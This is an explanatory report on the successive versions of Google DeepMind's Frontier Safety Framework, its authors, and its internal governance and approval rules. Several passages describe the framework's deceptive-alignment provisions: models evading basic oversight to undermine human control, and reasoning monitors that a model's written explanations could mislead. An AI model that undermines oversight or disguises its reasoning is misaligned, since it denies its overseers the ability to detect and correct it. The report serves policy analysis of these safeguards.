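# Who wrote and who oversees Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework

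## What is the Framework, and what did each version change?

The Frontier Safety Framework is a document in which Google DeepMind, the Google laboratory that develops the Gemini models, sets out how it checks its most capable AI models for severe dangers and what it does when it finds them. It covers a small number of dangers, such as a model helping someone carry out a biological attack or speeding up AI research faster than society can adapt. Google DeepMind was the third frontier AI company to adopt such a document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. Version 1.0 appeared on 17 May 2024, version 2.0 on 4 February 2025, version 3.0 on 22 September 2025 and version 3.1 on 17 April 2026.

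The basic procedure has stayed much the same across versions, but Google DeepMind has changed where the thresholds lie, when it tests, and how firmly it promises to act. Some of these changes involved only a word or two.

### From a danger to a decision

Google DeepMind's staff trace the main ways a model could contribute to a kind of harm, then identify the minimum ability it would need to contribute in any one of them. They call this a Critical Capability Level (CCL), a level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) gives the reasoning for biology. Non-experts don't know how to obtain or use many dangerous agents. A model that supplied that knowledge would remove this obstacle, so the framework set one CCL at the point where a model significantly helps a non-expert develop a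 known biological threat. Because the definition leaves out safeguards, a model can reach a CCL and still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough.

Staff then run early warning evaluations, which test how close a model is to a CCL. They give the model extra software and tools, since users are likely to do the same after release. Each CCL has an alert threshold set slightly below it. A model that crosses this threshold has not necessarily reached the CCL, but may do so before the next round of testing. The gap between the two is a safety buffer. If models improve faster than expected, Google DeepMind may test more often or move the alert threshold.

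Once a model crosses an alert threshold, staff analyse how close it is to the CCL and draw up a response plan, which consists mostly of mitigations. Security mitigations guard against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. Deployment mitigations, which include safety training, filters and monitoring, guard against harmful use or behaviour of a deployed model.

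For a model at a CCL, staff also write a safety case, which is a checkable argument that they have reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A governance body inside Google reviews it before release. This process involves a lot of judgment, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

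### Version 1.0: thresholds without matching safeguards

Version 1.0 had seven CCLs in four domains: autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity, and machine learning research and development (ML R&D). The autonomy CCL described a model able to acquire resources and use them to run extra copies of itself on rented hardware. Google DeepMind aimed to test its models each time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that follows the main run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

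Google DeepMind drew up two scales for safeguards. Five security levels ran from ordinary industry practice to model weights that people generally cannot access. Four deployment levels ran from routine safety training to high confidence that nobody can access the dangerous capability, which Google DeepMind called an open research problem. It listed matching these levels to CCLs as future work, so readers could not tell how well it would protect a model that helps amateurs with bioweapons.

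Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* that the mitigation levels involve a trade-off, because stronger measures may slow innovation and reduce access to useful abilities. They aimed to implement the whole Framework by early 2025.

### Version 2.0: security levels and safety cases

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) added the missing mapping from CCLs to security levels. The company replaced its own security scale with one from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND's scale grades protection for model weights by the attackers it should withstand. The framework recommended RAND level 2 for the CCLs on cyber attacks and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, level 3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI development, and level 4 for one that automates it.

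Google DeepMind gives less protection to a model useful for weapons than to one useful for AI research, based on who would steal the weights and what they could do with them. The poorly resourced groups that gain most from help with a weapon are unlikely to carry out a serious theft, while a stolen model that accelerates AI research could bring the thief other dangerous capabilities. *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) adds that uncontrolled spread of such models could undermine society's ability to manage the pace of AI development. Google DeepMind adopted RAND's goals and principles but not its list of concrete measures, so outsiders have no checklist to hold the company to.

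Version 2.0 also dropped the scale for deployment mitigations. Version 1.0 had included a safety case at only one deployment level. Version 2.0 made that level's procedure the standard for every misuse CCL because, according to Google DeepMind, all critical capabilities warrant a thorough process.

Google DeepMind removed the autonomy domain. It explained in a footnote that a new section on deceptive alignment covered most of the advanced risk, and that the remaining misuse risk needed no heightened deployment safeguards. It also removed a CCL for models that help trained scientists create novel biological threats, without a comparable explanation. It replaced the sixfold and three-month figures in the testing schedule with a statement that it intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", and gave no reason for the change.

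Deceptive alignment here means the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The new section was exploratory and had two levels. At the lower level, a model is aware enough of its situation, and skilled enough at evading basic oversight, that Google DeepMind cannot rule out that it could undermine human control. For this level, the company proposed an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, monitoring is no longer enough, and the company proposed only further research. It took no view on how likely these scenarios were, but thought the field should prepare for them.

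### Version 3.0: manipulation, internal use and acceptable risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) added a critical capability level (CCL) for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in ways that could reasonably result in severe harm. The company labelled the CCL exploratory. In *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) presented it as an application of Google's earlier research on manipulation by generative AI.

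This version also set out risk acceptance criteria, the conditions under which Google DeepMind treats a model's remaining risk as tolerable. A model below every CCL meets them automatically. A model at a misuse CCL meets them if deployment mitigations have reduced the risk enough and security is adequate.

For the ML R&D CCLs, the company extended safety case reviews to large-scale deployments inside Google. A model that automates AI research could cause harm without being released to customers. Flynn and colleagues gave two reasons: such a model might act in ways nobody directed, and a company is likely to build it into its AI development process. The separate section on misalignment (models whose aims diverge from their operators') became "illustrative only", with no acceptance criteria.

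Version 3.0 removed measurable thresholds from several definitions. In version 2.0, a model reached the CCL for help with major cyber attacks if it cut overall costs or resources by "an order of magnitude or more" compared with the AI tools of 2024. In version 3.0, it had to provide enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale". Version 3.0 also dropped a second cyber CCL, for cheap automated attacks on poorly defended organisations. Flynn and colleagues wrote that they had sharpened the definitions to identify the threats that deserve the strictest treatment. The new wording focuses on harm, which suits the Framework's purpose, but it makes it harder for anyone outside Google to tell whether a model has reached a CCL.

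Google DeepMind now tied its testing schedule to model releases. It said it would assess risk for the first external deployment of a new frontier model, and again for later versions with meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance.

### Version 3.1: a lower tier of thresholds

Version 3.1 introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. In a passage added to their September post, Flynn and colleagues wrote that the purpose was to spot less extreme risks sooner. Unlike alert thresholds, which signal that a CCL may be near, TCLs mark risks that call for assessment and mitigation in their own right.

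There are two such levels. The CBRN one closely copies the CBRN CCL but replaces "severe" harm with "significant" harm, and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework never explains how the two differ in practice. The other, called Stealth and Situational Awareness, repeats the lower deceptive alignment level of version 2.0 almost word for word. That level was an illustration with no consequences in version 3.0, but in version 3.1 a model that reaches it triggers periodic assessments of misalignment risk, including the risk from use inside Google. Version 3.1 also drops the higher level, where monitoring fails, and puts misalignment in the same domain as ML R&D.

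Google DeepMind raised its recommendation for the three misuse CCLs to "Security Level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND level 2. Examples include background checks, dedicated insider-risk teams and round-the-clock incident response. The company also replaced "large scale" internal deployments with "high-risk" ones, meaning uses such as building internal security systems or automating ML R&D. This is probably an improvement, since a few copies of a model in high-risk uses could matter more than thousands answering routine questions.

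Version 3.1 narrowed the written rule for when a new risk assessment is required. A material increase in performance was enough under version 3.0, but under version 3.1 Google DeepMind must also believe that the increase could undermine its earlier reasons for accepting the risk.

Version 3.1 seems to be the latest. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, found that it was still the newest version in late September 2026, and Google DeepMind's safety page lists it first. Google DeepMind's October report, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), still organizes its assessments by CCL and TCL.

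### One threshold through four versions

The lower of the two ML R&D thresholds shows how much can change in a single sentence.

| Version | What the model does | How much acceleration | Recommended security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | "Could significantly accelerate AI research" | For example, algorithmic progress at "3X" the pace | None specified |
| 2.0 | "Can or has been used to accelerate AI development" | For example, AI progress at "2x" the 2020–2024 rate | RAND level 3 |
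| 3.0 and 3.1 | "Has been used to accelerate AI development" | "Substantially" faster than "historical rates" | Level 3 |

The move from 3X to 2x did not necessarily make the threshold stricter. The 3X figure measures the pace of algorithmic progress, while the 2x figure measures the pace of overall AI progress, which also depends on growth in computing power. Suppose algorithms and computing power each supply half of overall progress. If a model triples the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as before, overall progress runs at ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 times its old rate, and the two thresholds coincide. If algorithms supply only a third, the same tripling yields about 1.7 times the old rate, so version 2.0's threshold is harder to reach. Google DeepMind published no conversion between the two measures, so it's unclear whether it meant to tighten the threshold.

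From version 3.0 on there is no number, and the company alone judges what counts as "substantially". The change from "could" to "has been used" may matter more, because a model now meets the threshold only after it has been used to accelerate research, rather than as soon as it has the ability. Read literally, this means a new and untried model cannot be at this CCL, however capable it is.

In partial defence, Google DeepMind argued that attackers may work harder than its own testers to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, but that nobody is likely to put significantly more effort into ML R&D than a frontier AI company. Its record of its own research speed is therefore good evidence, and version 3.0 allowed the alert threshold to rest on that record. The higher ML R&D threshold, for full automation, is still worded in terms of what a model "can" do. Relying on the record would give some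 warning if acceleration builds gradually, but much less if one new model brought a jump.

### The promise to pause

In Version 1.0, Google DeepMind wrote that if a model crossed an alert threshold before the right safeguards were ready, it "would put on hold" further deployment or development, "or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. Because it could choose the second option, this was not an unconditional promise to stop. Either option had to ensure that no model would reach a CCL without appropriate security, and that no model at a CCL would be deployed without appropriate deployment mitigations.

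In version 2.0, Google DeepMind wrote that the response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" until adequate mitigations were possible. This wording replaced the earlier "would" with "may" and dropped the guaranteed result. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no sentence about a hold. Flynn and colleagues did not mention the removal when they announced version 3.0.

Version 3.0 broadened the rule on release. Under version 2.0, a model at a CCL needed an approved safety case before "general availability", meaning public release without significant restrictions. Under version 3.0, it needed one before any external deployment. Version 3.1 relaxed this slightly by allowing a governance body to let a small group of trusted testers use a model before the full capability assessment, if the body finds the remaining risk acceptable.

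Versions 3.0 and 3.1 no longer mention stopping development. They expressly exempt "further development" from the requirement for deployment mitigations. Further development requires only security, and Google DeepMind may accept less than the recommended level of security if it judges the protection adequate.

### What rivals do

In Version 2.0, Google DeepMind openly left itself a way out, writing that its adoption of the Framework's protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". Its announcement described security as a collective-action problem, because one company's precautions do much less good if an equally dangerous model can leak from a competitor.

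Version 3.0 dropped that clause. Google DeepMind still argued that mitigations protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, but no longer concluded that it might not adopt them. However, when deciding whether a model at a misuse CCL is safe enough to release, the company may now consider what other public models can do and how well their makers protect them. If a competitor's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, the added risk from Google's release "is likely low". Security can likewise count as adequate if it matches that of comparable models. Version 3.1 keeps both provisions.

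This is a reasonable way to estimate the harm from one release, because an attacker who already has an unguarded model gains little from a second, better guarded one. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful developer sets the standard for the rest. Version 2.0 let competitors' conduct affect whether Google followed the Framework. Since version 3.0, it can affect whether a given model satisfies the Framework, so Google could relax its safeguards and still comply fully. However, the factors for judging deployment mitigations at the ML R&D thresholds do not include competitors' models.

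### Was version 1.0 "weak and unambitious"?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who followed AI companies' safety policies closely, gave that verdict in 2024. He thought the planned tests were reasonable and the risk categories well chosen. His main complaint was that the document contained plans but no commitments. It often used the word "aim" but never used "commit". He argued that Google DeepMind could not have committed to much anyway, because the document didn't tie any test result to a particular safeguard.

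Version 2.0 largely answered this last point by recommending a security level for every misuse CCL and requiring a safety case. The rule that release must wait for an approved safety case is a firmer commitment than anything in version 1.0. But the testing schedule, which Stein-Perlman had already criticized as only an aim, became vaguer in 2.0, and 3.0 replaced it with the release-based rule.

He also pointed out that version 1.0 left unclear whether "deployment" included use inside the company, where much of the risk from automated AI research may lie. Version 2.0 did little to clarify this. Version 3.0 resolved the question for the ML R&D thresholds, but its misuse safeguards still apply only to external deployment.

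Stein-Perlman was also disappointed that some employees could access the weights on their own at every security level except the highest. Under version 3.0, measures against such access may be part of level 3, in which case they would not apply to the weapons, cyber and manipulation CCLs, which are at level 2. Version 3.1 adds measures against insiders, which narrows that gap.

He found the thresholds high, and noted that almost any of them would be a very big deal if a model reached it. Neither 2.0 nor 3.0 clearly lowered them, and the focus on "severe scale" in 3.0 may have raised them. Google DeepMind eventually responded by adding TCLs below them. He also objected that the company did not explain how it would recognise a model approaching a CCL. That objection still applies, because none of the later versions gives the test scores that define an alert threshold.

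The criticism that still applies most is about the role of outsiders. In 2024 Google DeepMind was only "exploring" how to involve independent parties and whom to alert when a model crossed a threshold. In versions 2.0 and 3.0 it wrote that it "may" use external evaluators or engage external actors. It also said it would "aim" to inform governments if a model at a CCL posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it did not promise to tell the public. Two years after Stein-Perlman raised this criticism, the paper *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* makes much the same complaint that Google DeepMind still does not specify when outside experts would take part, what role they would have or what information they would receive.

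## Who wrote it, and what were their jobs?

Google DeepMind has credited 62 people with work on the first two versions of the Framework, but nobody with drafting the later two. Lewis Ho is the first developer listed for both version 1.0 and version 2.0. Anca Dragan, Helen King, Allan Dafoe and Four Flynn have signed announcements of the Framework. Google DeepMind lists these four as leaders of the work, and none of them is on either list of developers.

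### Signatures and credits

Dragan, King and Dafoe signed the announcement of version 1.0 in May 2024, and Flynn, King and Dragan signed the announcement of version 3.0 in September 2025. These signatures mostly show who spoke for the company. *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* (Albergotti, 2024) attributed a remark about balancing risk against innovation to "the company". The same sentence appears in the version 1.0 announcement, so that post is a poor guide to what any one of its signatories personally thought.

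The acknowledgements are more useful because they separate the people who developed the document from those who led the work. Version 1.0 lists eight developers, seven leaders and 26 other contributors. Version 2.0 lists five developers, nine leaders and 33 other contributors. The February 2025 announcement has no byline, but it ends with the same 47 names as version 2.0.

| Version | Signed the announcement | Developers | Leaders |
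|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Dragan, King, Dafoe | Lewis Ho, Rohin Shah, Celine Smith, Seb Farquhar, Seb Krier, Dave Orr, Max Poletto, Claudia van der Salm | Dafoe, King, Tom Lue, Nicklas Lundblad, Demis Hassabis, Dragan, Shane Legg |
| 2.0 | Nobody | Ho, Smith, van der Salm, Joslyn Barnhart, Shah | Dafoe, Dragan, Andy Song, Hassabis, Flynn, Jennifer Beroshi, King, Lundblad, Lue |
| 3.0 | Flynn, King, Dragan | Not named | Not named |
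| 3.1 | Passage added to the version 3.0 post | Not named | Not named |

Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no acknowledgements. Google DeepMind announced 3.1 by adding a passage to its September 2025 post, which kept its three signatures. Those signatures are seven months older than the passage, so they don't show who wrote the passage. Outsiders also can't tell who drafted the changes in 3.0, including the removal of the sentence about pausing development.

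### The people who drafted it

Ho, Shah, Smith and van der Salm developed both credited versions, 1.0 and 2.0. Joslyn Barnhart, who contributed to 1.0, was the fifth developer of 2.0. Farquhar and Krier were developers of 1.0 and contributors to 2.0. Orr and Poletto are credited only on 1.0.

Ho is named first on both lists and may have done the most work. Neither list is alphabetical, and research papers usually name the main contributor first. But Google DeepMind doesn't explain the order, so this is only a reasonable guess. It doesn't give Ho's job title either.

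An undated profile on the website of FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, lists Rohin Shah as "AGI Safety & Alignment Team Lead". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. That job is closest to the parts of the Framework about models that undermine human control, which first appeared in version 2.0, but the credits don't say who wrote which passages.

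The Frontier Safety Team coordinated the work on version 1.0 across the company. According to Dragan and colleagues, the team's job was to advance the science of assessing severe risks and to refine the Framework as that science improved. The team had already built tests for dangerous abilities, with an emphasis on autonomous AI agents, and tried them on Google DeepMind's best models.

The Framework depends on getting a warning before a model acquires a dangerous ability, and the team also researched how to do this. A failed test alone doesn't show developers whether the model was close to passing, and an alert threshold is only useful if staff can recognise a near miss. The team therefore described ways to measure how close a model is to succeeding at a task it still fails, and collected predictions about future abilities from expert forecasters.

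Dragan and colleagues did not list the team's members. The work involved several departments, so some of the eight developers may not have been on the team.

### Researchers, lawyers and executives

The credits don't include job titles, but other sources give some. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) identified Tom Lue as Google DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page lists Lila Ibrahim, a contributor to version 2.0, as chief operating officer. James Manyika, who contributed to both versions, was Google's senior vice president of technology and society when Fortune (2023) reported that he would also take over Google Research. Mikel Rodriguez, who also contributed to version 2.0, describes leading research in the company's Frontier & AGI Security Group.

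This mix suggests that the Framework was company policy from the beginning, rather than just a proposal from safety researchers. Security staff know what it would take to protect model weights to a given standard, so they are more likely to be able to carry out a policy they helped write.

It also means that people with other responsibilities had a say in how much Google promised. A general counsel has to think about the legal risk of a firm commitment. Hassabis ran the laboratory and was responsible for its models, and he also led work on the rules for releasing them. None of this shows that lawyers or executives weakened the text. The credits don't show who changed "would" to "may" in the passage about pausing, or why.

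Lue's public comments may help explain another change, the removal of the sixfold rule for testing. When version 2.0 came out, he told Semafor that new abilities were emerging from models that do more computation while answering and from agents that use tools, so safety tests had to evolve. A rule tied mainly to training would miss some of those gains. Lue was not asked about the sixfold rule in the published interview, so this may not be why Google DeepMind dropped it, but it would have been a good reason.

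The leadership changed a little between the two versions. Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, moved from leader to contributor, and Beroshi moved the other way. Flynn and Song were new. Across all categories, 26 of the 41 people credited on version 1.0 are also credited on 2.0. A missing name is weak evidence about anyone's job, particularly since Google DeepMind also thanked "many others" for their input on 1.0.

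### The four signatories

**Anca Dragan** is the person most consistently named in public on Google DeepMind's frontier safety work. Dragan signed both of the bylined Framework announcements and the October 2026 safety post for Gemini 4 Argon. FAR.AI's profile *Anca Dragan* lists Dragan as director of AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and associate professor at the University of California, Berkeley. Sumability's *DeepMind Forms New AI Safety Group to Address Harms*, a short news summary, reports that Dragan came from the self-driving car company Waymo to lead a new AI Safety and Alignment organisation. The organisation included a team for AGI safety, so the Framework's provisions on misalignment match Dragan's job most closely. Its remit was wider than the Framework's and also covered everyday harms such as bad medical advice. According to Sumability, Dragan said DeepMind would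 invest more in safety frameworks and monitoring, both of which later became part of its approach to severe risks.

**Allan Dafoe** signed the first announcement, in 2024, with Dragan and King, and led the work on versions 1.0 and 2.0. Dafoe's field is AI governance, which is closest to the Framework's basic design of deciding in advance which abilities call for which precautions. In the 2024 post, the three presented the Framework as an early attempt. They wrote that the risks were beyond the reach of the models of the time, and that the company expected to revise its approach with experience of using it. Dafoe did not sign the September 2025 announcement, but that isn't evidence of a changed job, because version 3.0 has no credits and Dafoe may have worked on it without signing the post.

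**Four Flynn** works on security and is first credited on version 2.0, as one of its leaders. That version's security recommendations are the part of the Framework closest to Flynn's field, although Google DeepMind hasn't said that Flynn wrote them. In September 2025 Flynn was the first of three signatories of the version 3.0 announcement. The three wrote that the company applies safety and security measures as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches a CCL, so the Framework's thresholds mark where the strictest treatment begins.

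**Helen King** signed both announcements and led the work on both credited versions. Semafor described King as senior director of responsibility in February 2025. Google DeepMind's undated safety page lists King as "VP, Responsibility" and as co-chair, with Ibrahim, of an internal review council. King's job is therefore closest to the Framework's reviews of whether a model is safe enough to release.

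King is also the only one of the four quoted on the Framework's subject in press coverage of version 2.0. King told Semafor that "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, might give people more insight into how they work, and compared this to a school exam "when you have to explain your thinking". Version 2.0's automated monitor relied on the same idea. The exam comparison is a bit generous, because pupils and models can both write a tidy explanation that doesn't match how they got the answer.

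### Advice from outside

At the end of version 2.0, Google DeepMind thanked seven organisations and several independent researchers for their input. Apollo Research and METR test AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Redwood Research studies how to keep control of models that may be working against their operators. The UK AI Safety Institute is a government body. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Centre for the Governance of AI work on policy.

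Google DeepMind did not say what any of them advised or whether it followed the advice. In its footnotes, version 2.0 refers readers to the UK institute's template for one type of safety case. The footnotes of both credited versions also cite METR's 2023 article on responsible scaling policies, the type of document the Framework is. METR was also the only outside organisation that Google DeepMind thanked in version 1.0. METR's influence on the general approach therefore seems fairly clear, but there is much less evidence of what the other organisations contributed.

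The list is also narrower than the announcement suggests. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that it had worked with experts in industry, academia and government, but the post did not name their organisations. The seven include no university and no rival developer of frontier models, although the independent researchers may include academics. Giving input also does not mean that an organisation approved the result. The person who wrote the critical paper on version 3.1 works at one of the seven, the Centre for the Governance of AI.

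### Changes in 2026

Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026. Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, announced that Hassabis would become the laboratory's chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu took over as its head, reporting to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and responsible for developing the Gemini models. Kavukcuoglu is not among the 62 people credited on versions 1.0 and 2.0, but he could have worked on the later versions without a credit. The two messages to staff don't mention the Framework or who would take over Hassabis's part in it.

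A second reorganisation involved staff whose daily work was closer to the Framework. In late August, DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that in early September Google would move an AI responsibility team of about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, its lobbying and public policy division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, adds that the team's work included testing models for nuclear, biological and chemical risks. These risks fall within one of the Framework's domains, so the move probably affected people who run tests for the Framework.

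Some team members feared they would lose access to the work of Gemini's developers and no longer know which questions to ask. Several asked to transfer to research teams staying in DeepMind, and Google refused. The company said bringing its responsibility teams closer together would strengthen their influence on the safety of its models.

The staff's worry about access seems to outweigh any gain in independence from moving testers out of the laboratory that builds the models. Testers who can't see how a model is being developed are likely to miss things, and a lobbying division has its own reasons to prefer reassuring results. Blueprint for Free Speech does not say whether King, whose title covers responsibility, moved with the team.

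The most recent post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), presented Google's approach to safety and security for that model on 13 October 2026. Raluca Ada Popa, a security researcher at both Google DeepMind and Berkeley, gave a conference talk in May, *Securing Gemini from Cyberattack Misuse* (2026), on preventing people from using the models for hacking. Flynn, King and Dafoe did not sign the October post, but it announced a model rather than a new version of the Framework, so their absence doesn't imply that any of them had left or changed jobs.

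## Who inside Google decides, and who can hold Google to it?

Someone at Google has to approve the release of a model that has reached a CCL, but the current Framework doesn't identify who. Google DeepMind named three councils in version 2.0 and removed the names in version 3.0. Two outside authorities have some power over the company: the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act, and California's attorney general, who can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own safety framework.

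### Three names, then none

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind promised a response plan for any model that crossed an alert threshold, but did not name a body to approve the plan or a later release.

Version 2.0 was the most specific about who decides. It said response plans would need approval from governance bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council "and/or" the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the Framework. But "such as" allows some other body to approve a plan, and "and/or" means that one council might be enough. For the safety case, on which a model's general release depends, the company referred only to "the appropriate corporate governance body".

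In version 3.0, Google DeepMind dropped the names, the AGI Safety Council's review role and the sentence requiring approval of response plans. It kept the approval of safety cases but assigned it to "the appropriate governance function".

Version 3.1 has the same phrase and a new three-sentence governance section. In it, Google DeepMind calls its internal governance "well-established and comprehensive" and mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures. It names no council, committee or job title.

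### What the councils do

The Responsibility and Safety Council is the best documented of the three. A March 2026 copy of Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page describes it as a longstanding internal review group, co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King. It evaluates research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, which are general rules for the company's AI work. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in December that the council also monitors emerging risks and reviews ethics and safety assessments. Both co-chairs worked on version 2.0 of the framework, so they helped write rules that the council may have to apply.

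Shane Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from more powerful future systems. In April, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that the council analyses risks and best practices and makes recommendations on safety measures. That sounds advisory, but version 2.0 of the framework, published two months earlier, listed the council among the bodies that approve response plans. The council could do both, but it would be a much weaker check if it only made recommendations than if staff needed its approval.

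Version 2.0 names the Trust & Compliance Council but does not give its members or powers. The name suggests a company-wide body outside the laboratory, which may make it the most independent of the three, but that is a guess.

It's unclear whether all three still exist. The safety page listed the first two in March 2026, before that summer's reorganisations, and Pichai and Hassabis did not mention any of the councils in their August messages to staff. Moving the AI responsibility team to Google's global affairs division may have affected King's council in particular, since King's title covers responsibility. DIGITIMES reported internal concern that the move could make the team less independent and less able to identify risks and cybersecurity threats in new models. If a council relies on that team's assessments, its decisions could get worse even if its membership stays the same.

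### The forum that approves releases

The most likely decision-maker today is a fourth body, Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum, which "approves model releases" according to Google's February *Progress Report* (2026). Google doesn't say in the report who sits on the forum, or whether it is the Framework's "appropriate governance function". The report's passage on governance forums doesn't mention the three councils.

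That passage does describe an AGI Futures Council, made up of senior Google managers and board members of Alphabet, Google's parent company. The council advises the board and management on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, but Google does not describe any role for it in approving particular models.

Some of the reporting lines are public. Stanford's undated profile *Tom Lue* lists Lue as Google DeepMind's vice president of frontier AI global affairs, overseeing its frontier AI safety and governance teams as well as its legal and public policy teams. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has run the laboratory since August 2026, reports to Sundar Pichai, so a dispute that the laboratory's leaders couldn't settle would presumably go to Pichai, though the Framework doesn't confirm this.

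### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a new model crosses the alert threshold for help with major cyber attacks, and further analysis then puts it at the CCL. The table shows which steps need approval under each version.

| Step | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response plan | Approval by bodies such as the three councils | No approver named | No approver named |
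| Release to a few trusted testers | No approval required | Approval of the safety case | Approval of the remaining risk, including a safety case |
| Release to the public | Approval of the safety case | Approval of the safety case | Approval of the remaining risk, including a safety case |
| Use inside Google | No approval required | No approval required | No approval required |
| Major change to the safety case after release | No approval required | New review | New review |

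Version 2.0 required two approvals, one for the response plan and one for the safety case. The safety case needed approval only before "general availability", so Google could have given a model to selected customers before that approval.

Version 3.0 closed that gap but removed the earlier approval. This was probably a net improvement for people outside Google, since approval now comes before any of them can use the model. But the earlier approval ensured that a governance body learned about a dangerous model while staff were still planning how to handle it. Under 3.0, the first required approval may come after staff have built safeguards, written the safety case and perhaps planned a launch date.

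The Framework's lack of a named approver matters more in version 3.1 because a response plan can now include updating the alert threshold if staff judge that the risks are acceptable and that the model is still far from the CCL. Updating the threshold could be sensible if the original was too cautious, but it also changes when the next warning comes.

Version 3.1's exception for trusted testers waives the full capability assessment, but the governance body must still find the risk acceptable, even if the model has reached a threshold. The exception seems reasonable for a handful of vetted testers, although the body would have less evidence about what the model can do.

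None of the three versions requires approval to use this model inside Google. In version 3.1, the company says existing controls, such as background checks and access restrictions, deal adequately with misuse by insiders.

The rules are stricter for models that speed up AI research, which also need approval before some uses inside Google. Version 3.0 introduced this requirement for large-scale uses, and version 3.1 applies it to "high-risk" uses.

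Version 3.1 also extends the approval requirement to models at the lower thresholds, the TCLs. A model at the CBRN TCL needs approval before external deployment, and one at the Stealth and Situational Awareness TCL also needs it before high-risk internal use. There is no TCL for cyber attacks, so a model just short of the cyber CCL needs no approval under these rules.

### The yearly check

Version 3.0 required Google DeepMind to make sure the Framework was "updated at least once a year". Version 3.1 requires it to be "reviewed at least once a year", so a year can pass without any change to the text. The requirement weakened less than this suggests, because version 3.0 also stated that the company "may" make changes after its yearly assessment. Both versions call for an earlier review if Google has reasonable grounds to believe that the Framework's adequacy, or Google's adherence to it, has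 been materially undermined.

The assessment covers whether the Framework is still adequate and whether Google has followed it. The check on whether Google has followed it is the closest thing in the Framework to an audit. Version 2.0 had only the AGI Safety Council's periodic review of implementation. But Google assesses itself, and the results go to "the appropriate corporate governance bodies". The company doesn't promise to publish them, so it could find a breach without the public hearing of it.

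### Telling governments

In 2024, Google DeepMind was exploring policies for alerting outsiders ("relevant stakeholder bodies") fairly early, when a model met an evaluation threshold. It was also considering sharing its mitigation plans and their outcomes in some cases.

From version 2.0 onwards, the trigger for telling governments comes later. The company aims to do so only if it judges that a model at a CCL poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, and only where sharing would help make AI safer. It may share the model's relevant characteristics, test results and mitigation plans, subject to confidentiality.

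Google makes each of these judgments itself, and "aim" is not a promise. The word "unmitigated" also greatly narrows the provision. If Google follows its own release rules, it shouldn't release a model at a CCL to the public until the risks are acceptable. The provision would then mostly cover models still inside the company, stolen weights, and safeguards that fail after release. These are important cases, but a government would not necessarily hear about a model that reached a CCL and went on sale with safeguards Google considered good enough.

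### Who can block a release?

*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique by a Centre for the Governance of AI team member, describes the update as an improvement overall but calls the new governance section "thin". According to the critique, Google leaves out who makes each decision, how staff escalate a concern, whether anyone has the power to stop a release, and how the company settles disputes between its teams. The views are the author's, not the centre's official position. Google does not appear to have replied publicly.

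The criticism seems right. In the cyber example, security staff might think the safeguards are too weak while the product team disagrees. Version 3.1 requires a governance body to find the remaining risk acceptable, so in principle that body can refuse. But nothing in the text shows whether security staff can take their objection to it directly, whether it decides by vote, or whether a senior executive can overrule it. Google may well have clear internal rules on this, and publishing the body's name and its right to refuse would reveal little that is commercially sensitive.

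The author also compared Google with Anthropic, which has said it will seek external review of its risk reports under certain conditions. In version 3.1, Google DeepMind writes that it will involve outside experts "as needed".

### The EU's code of practice

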